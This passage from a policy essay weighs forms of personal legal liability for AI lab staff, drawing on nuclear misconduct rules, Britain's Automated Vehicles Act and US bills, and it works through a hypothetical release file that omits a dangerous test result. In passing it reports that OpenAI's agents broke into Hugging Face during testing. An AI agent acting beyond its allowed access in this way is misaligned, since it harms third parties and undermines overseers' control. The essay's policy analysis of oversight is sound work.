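A lab could respond to personal liability by handing its riskiest tests to the outside testers that labs already use. This would not help the lab much if the law still held it liable for the contractor's mistakes. The contractor's staff would be worse off than the lab's, because a small firm is less able to cover its employees' legal costs.

Moving abroad may protect engineers less than they expect. Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, lived in the Netherlands, and in May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. Withdrawing a product from one country is much easier than moving. In spring 2024, after American prosecutors charged the developers of another privacy tool, Samourai Wallet, the French company ACINQ removed its Phoenix bitcoin wallet from US app stores, then brought it back about a year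 later. The link to legal risk is clearer here than in the Chinese resignations, because ACINQ said at the time that it was uncertain how US authorities would treat wallet providers. An AI lab could similarly withhold a model from users in a state with strict rules without moving its engineers.

Companies can also change which law governs their managers by registering in another state, without moving anyone. Nevada reduced the personal liability of directors and officers in 2001. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen cite a study by Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust, which found that companies registered there then lost value and had to correct their accounts more often. Registering elsewhere wouldn't help an AI engineer much, because the law that applies to a negligence claim generally depends on where the injury happened, not where the company is registered.

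### A reason to refuse

Supporters of personal liability would reply that some work ought to slow down, and that the law is working as intended if an engineer abandons a release because the testing was inadequate. Liability also strengthens an engineer's objections to a manager. The manager can argue that a worry is excessive, but "I could be sued for this" is harder to dismiss, particularly if the manager could be sued too.

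The Chinese voting figures are some of the best evidence for this view. In the four and a half months after the Kangmei judgment, independent directors withheld approval 76 times, up from 18 in the same period a year earlier. They were more likely to do so at companies that had broken rules or had weak internal controls, so they were not objecting to everything. The increase is probably too large to be due to chance, although a few troubled companies could account for many of the votes.

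But half of the increase came from directors who said they were unable to express an opinion. Such a statement warns investors that something may be wrong, but it also protects the director without identifying the problem. An AI evaluator could do the same by writing that there was not enough evidence to judge whether a model was safe. This would still be useful if the lab had to run more tests before release, but not if a manager could approve the release anyway.

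Directors also have a power that most engineers lack, because a board must vote on proposals and record objections. An engineer who refuses a task can lose it to a colleague. Even so, Beneish and colleagues found that directors who dissented because they couldn't tell whether the accounts were reliable were more likely to resign later.

### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter shows

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several rival AI companies published a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures by that evening, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026,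 *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces the full text, which does not mention personal liability.

Most signatories needed little courage to sign the letter, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and Amodei signed it. Even so, 267 of them, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may just have wanted privacy, but this suggests that many staff are wary of putting their names to a statement about risk even when their employer agrees with it. The signatories were also a minority of staff, about 10 percent at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind, according to one estimate based on LinkedIn's employee counts.

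The letter is better evidence about why staff feel unable to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", and Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, blamed competition for keeping work on catastrophic risks to a minimum. If they are right, supporters of personal liability can argue that much of the work it would delay already seems rushed to the people doing it. But liability would leave the competition in place. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." An American law could bind every American lab at once, but not their Chinese competitors.

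Personal liability might also have led fewer people to put their names to the letter. The 867 people who signed openly put in writing that AI development could outpace their ability to control it. Ball, one of them, said that failing to plan for a slowdown "would be negligent". A plaintiff could quote such statements to show that a signatory had foreseen the general danger, so a cautious lawyer would probably have advised against signing, even though the statements would not prove that the signatory knew about a particular flaw.

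A few employees have gone further. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Sanders and Casar bill, which includes prison terms, was endorsed by Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who had also signed the letter. Endorsing the bill is closer to accepting personal risk, but people who think nobody should build superintelligence can obey the ban by not building it. Accepting personal liability for an honest mistake in work they intend to continue would be a much bigger commitment, and neither signing the letter nor endorsing the bill involved it.

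## Which forms of personal liability would do the most good and the least damage?

Lawmakers could ask AI staff for much less than liability for honest mistakes. They have roughly five designs to choose from:

- Every engineer is liable for ordinary negligence. This is close to American law today, though plaintiffs rarely use it against anyone below the top.
- Individuals are liable only for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.
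- A few named officers have personal duties, as senior managers do in British banks.
- Giving a regulator false safety information is a crime.
- Only the company is liable, and the law protects employees who report problems.

American nuclear regulators and Britain's law on self-driving cars offer detailed versions of the narrower designs.

### The nuclear industry's deliberate misconduct rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the companies that run nuclear plants, but most people who work there don't have a licence of their own. Since 1991, a rule has let the NRC act against them anyway. The power reactor version, NRC's *Deliberate misconduct* (1998), covers a plant's employees, contractors, suppliers and consultants. It bars them from deliberately doing anything that puts the plant in breach of a federal rule or its licence, or that would have done so if nobody had noticed.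 It also bars them from submitting information they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC.

A person breaks the rule only if they know that their act would put the plant in breach, or that it violates one of the plant's own procedures, instructions, contracts or policies. A technician who knowingly skips a required safety check can therefore be guilty without having read the federal rule behind it, even if nobody is hurt, but one who forgets the check is not. In an AI lab, a similar rule would apply to an evaluator who knowingly recorded a pass for a test that never ran, but not to an engineer who forgot to disconnect a test environment from the internet.

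The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue a notice of violation, a fine or an order, but it seldom fines individuals. Its most serious penalty for them is usually an order banning them from licensed nuclear work, typically for up to five years. If a manager at an AI lab earned $1 million a year and could earn $300,000 in another industry, a five-year ban from AI work would cost them $3.5 million. A chance of a ban greater than one in 70 would then outweigh a $50,000 bonus for launching on time. The lab could compensate the manager for the lost pay, but it could not keep them in the job during the ban.

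The best-known cases came from Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In autumn 2001 the NRC wanted it and similar plants to check their reactor lids for cracks by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and its staff reassured the agency about earlier inspections. When the plant shut down in early 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the reactor's pressure. Acid deposits had hidden parts of the lid during the earlier inspections, and the company's letters had not made that clear.

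In January 2006 the NRC banned David Geisen, a former engineering manager at the plant, from the nuclear industry for five years. The following year a jury convicted him of making false statements. But in 2009 an NRC licensing board overturned the ban because the agency's staff hadn't proved that he knew the letters were wrong, and the commissioners upheld that decision in 2010. The two results are compatible because the jury could convict someone who had deliberately avoided learning the truth, while the NRC's rule required actual knowledge. By the time the board decided, Geisen had been out of the industry for more than three years.

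The NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014) proposed treating deliberate ignorance like knowledge. The power reactor rule still requires actual knowledge. The proposed wording would be better for AI labs, because an executive who suspects bad news can easily avoid hearing it.

The NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct by Unlicensed Persons* also extended the rule to six more categories, including people and companies still applying for a licence. A rule for AI labs would need the same extension, since a lab has the strongest reason to hide a bad result while it is seeking approval for a model.

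The rule depends on the plant having a licence and detailed federal requirements that it can breach. American AI labs have no such licence, so a copy of the rule would do little until Congress or a state imposed specific safety duties on the labs.

### Britain's self-driving car offences

The government must authorise a self-driving car before it can operate as one on British roads. The authorisation identifies the organisation responsible for the system, according to the official *Explanatory Notes* (2024). Under section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the government or provides safety information that is false or misleading. This also applies to a company that "is seeking to become" an authorised one, so it covers the documents submitted for approval.

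Under the Act, the company must nominate a person to be responsible for the information it provides. That person can be guilty too unless they took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence, and the company has a similar defence. A senior manager can be guilty if the offence happened with their consent or connivance. An individual can go to prison for up to two years.

Section 25 raises the maximum sentence to 14 years when honest information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the government would have refused authorisation if it had known. In a negligence claim against an AI evaluator, proving what would have happened otherwise would usually be the hardest step.

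Ministers call this a "duty of candour" for companies and their senior managers, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint. Nobody knows yet how well it works, because the offences are not in force. Gardner's *Automated Vehicles Act* describes the Act as a framework that needs detailed regulations. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles* consultation shows that officials were still drafting the safety principles after gathering evidence in summer 2025.

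The British offences and the NRC's rule reach different people. A middle manager who hides a result would break the NRC's rule, but might be neither the nominated individual nor a senior manager under the British Act. If the nominated individual did not know about the omission, they would still have to answer for it in Britain, but the NRC could not act against them.

### One missing test result

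Suppose an AI lab is about to release a new model. An evaluator finds that in 9 of 300 test conversations, the model told a user with signs of a severe allergic reaction to rest at home. The evaluator reports this in writing. The manager who compiles the release file leaves the report out, and an executive approves the release without hearing about it. Four months later, a user follows the same advice and dies.

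The manager may have deliberately hidden the result to protect the launch date. Or the manager may not have meant to hide it, but assumed the test was faulty without checking, or asked an AI model to compile the file and didn't notice that the result was missing.

| Design | Who could be liable | Who would speak up | What people would write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence for everyone | Manager, executive, possibly the evaluator | People with objections, but fewer with mistakes to admit | More warnings, fewer admissions |
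| Gross negligence or deliberate misconduct | Manager, if the omission was deliberate or reckless | Evaluators, and people who made honest mistakes if they trust the limit | Frank test notes, and reasons for leaving results out |
| Named officers | The executive, if they had that duty | Officers, who would ask for bad news | Approvals, and certificates from the staff below |
| False-information offence | Company and nominated individual, and in some versions the manager | Whoever is responsible for the file | Very long files, possibly covering fewer tests |
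| Company only, with protected reporting | Company | Evaluators, if they learn that the file is incomplete | Frank notes, but perhaps no record of who left the result out |

If every engineer is liable for negligence, the family can sue the manager whatever the reason for the omission, and might also sue the evaluator for not objecting when the release went ahead. The evaluator would have a good defence but would still need a lawyer. California law would usually require the lab to cover the costs of a manager who had only been careless. This design therefore frightens the evaluator, who did the right thing, without costing the careless manager much money.

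Limiting liability to deliberate or reckless conduct would give the evaluator's report more weight. A manager who has the report in writing can't easily deny knowing about the result, so hiding it becomes legally risky. Managers could avoid that risk by discouraging written reports, so the lab would have to forbid this. Staff would also have to trust that the limit protects them, since similar protection didn't lead emergency doctors to order fewer scans.

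A duty on the executive would work even if nobody hid anything. If an AI model dropped a bad result from the file, the manager wouldn't know and the evaluator wouldn't be to blame, but a regulator could still ask what the executive had done to make sure that bad results got through. One simple precaution would be to have evaluators send their findings directly to the person who approves the release. A more defensive executive would instead make every evaluator sign a certificate, as many chief executives did with their subordinates after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That would shift the liability back to the evaluator, so the law would have to say that the executive can't delegate it.

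A false-information offence works only if the file goes to a regulator. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency on an important matter is already a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, and prosecutors used that law against Geisen. Hiding an important fact is also a crime if the person has a legal duty to disclose it. Congress could therefore expose the manager to prosecution by requiring labs to submit all their test results, without creating a new offence.

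No false-information offence can punish a lab for hiding a result it never obtained, so a lab worried about prosecution could run fewer tests that might go badly, or avoid the long conversations in which models tend to fail. To prevent this, the regulator would have to specify some of the tests. The offence also wouldn't apply to a lab that honestly reported the 9 bad answers and released the model anyway, so someone would still need the power to stop the release.

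Company-only liability with protected reporting is the gentlest design and probably the best for encouraging candour about mistakes. The family could still sue the company. But the evaluator in this example might never see the finished file, and so might not know there was anything to report. Sending every evaluator a copy, with the right to attach a comment, would take almost no effort. The design also leaves the manager with little to fear beyond dismissal.

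Ordinary negligence is the worst of these options because it adds the most fear for the least deterrence. The NRC's approach covers people who hide a result, and a duty on the executive covers people in charge who fail to ask for it, so the two complement each other. Because neither would compensate the family, company liability would still be needed.

### A right to stop, and a reason to own up

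After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, American offshore regulators required oil companies to let anyone on a rig stop work in imminent danger, without reprisal, and to identify the person with final authority at each site. The rig's owner had already told its crew before the blowout that anyone could stop work, but a right like this is useful only if people feel able to use it.

In an AI lab, the right to stop work would be easiest to use during testing. If OpenAI had let the person on call pause any hacking test, and required a named manager to give written reasons for restarting it, its responders could have paused theirs more easily on June 27. Stopping a release is more expensive, and giving hundreds of people a veto over releases would tempt managers to exclude cautious staff from the project. Letting an evaluator demand a written answer from the executive would be more realistic.

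Immunity for prompt reports could follow aviation's example. An engineer who reported a mistake within, say, 72 hours of noticing it would face no fine, ban or personal lawsuit over it, while the company would remain liable to anyone injured. The protection should exclude deliberate concealment, or the manager in the example could hide the result until after the launch and then report the omission to escape punishment. A lab could promise not to punish honest reports, but only legislators could stop an injured family from suing the engineer who made one.

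Aviation reporting schemes usually exclude accidents from their protection. That makes sense if pilots and regulators can tell that an accident has happened. In an AI lab, the staff may be the only people who know that a model caused an injury, so excluding injuries would discourage the most urgent reports. An engineer also might not know yet whether anyone had been hurt, and so couldn't tell whether a report would be protected.

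Legislators might also want to stop employers from paying employees' penalties for deliberate misconduct. California's exception for knowingly illegal acts allows an employer to refuse to pay but doesn't require it to. Some local governments ignored similar rules for police officers, so a regulator would need to check that employers complied, or rely on barring people from the industry instead. Employers should still be able to pay for a lawyer until a court or agency has made a finding. Geisen's regulator eventually decided that it had not proved its case against him, and an engineer who couldn't afford several years of legal fees might have accepted the ban instead of contesting it.

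These forms of liability all depend on knowing who decided what. A useful release record would list the results that evaluators submitted, which of them the release file omitted and why, who approved the release, and what that person had seen. It should also list who could have delayed the release, so that investigators don't stop at the junior staff named in the logs. An engineer who accepted an AI model's summary shouldn't become the responsible person just because the software recorded a click.

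### What Congress and the White House have proposed

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison doesn't mention a duty on any named officer or engineer.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to company-only liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would help a company in Hugging Face's position. It might not help the family in the example, because the person who died was a user and the harm came from advice. The bill's sponsors also want civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety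 Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside labs to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. That could matter more than liability in a case like this, because the evaluators might find the bad advice themselves. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and a lab could release several models in that time.

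The *FRONTIER Act* also concentrates on companies. The July version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier developer as "an entity" and would require each large developer to publish a safety framework covering, among other things, its internal governance, how it decides whether to release a model, and how it responds to incidents. The list of required contents doesn't include naming a responsible officer. One added line could require this, and Anthropic has similarly proposed that each company identify a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for its framework.

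Even so, under the July version, breaking an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million and up to 10 years' imprisonment, according to PRIA, a site that summarises legislation. Only a person can serve a prison sentence, so the penalty presumably applies to individuals. An engineer would be at risk only after the government had ordered work on a model to stop or change, which is a much clearer standard than reasonable care.

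The FRONTIER Act is weaker on protected reporting. Its June predecessor, the Great American AI Act, had strong whistleblower protections, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that the July bill had none. It did let members of the public, possibly including evaluators, report incidents confidentially, but confidentiality does little to protect someone if only three people knew about the test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that most laws and proposals of this kind protect whistleblowers. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

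The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, 2026, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. To get approval, the company would have to submit evidence to a federal agency. A manager who knowingly falsified that evidence could be prosecuted under the existing law on false statements, even if the bill never mentions individuals.

California's frontier AI law, which fines only companies, forbids developers to make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Before passing it, legislators exempted reasonable statements made in good faith. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The NRC's rule does cover contractors. AI labs use outside testers, who may be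 the first to see a dangerous result and are easy to replace.

One older bill could reach engineers more directly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer as "a person who designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI product. In American statutes "person" usually includes companies, so the sponsors may have had only businesses in mind. But the bill would impose liability for defective design, and a plaintiff could argue that an employee who writes code fits the definition. Legislators who don't want to expose every programmer to lawsuits should say so in the definition.

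The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

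An auditor could have caught the missing result by comparing the evaluators' reports with the release file. This check would work whether the manager was dishonest or careless or the software had failed, and it would not require a lawsuit. But the auditor works for the lab and would need access to the original reports, not just the release file. The standards for internal controls could require each lab to provide that access and to record who approved a release and what they had seen.
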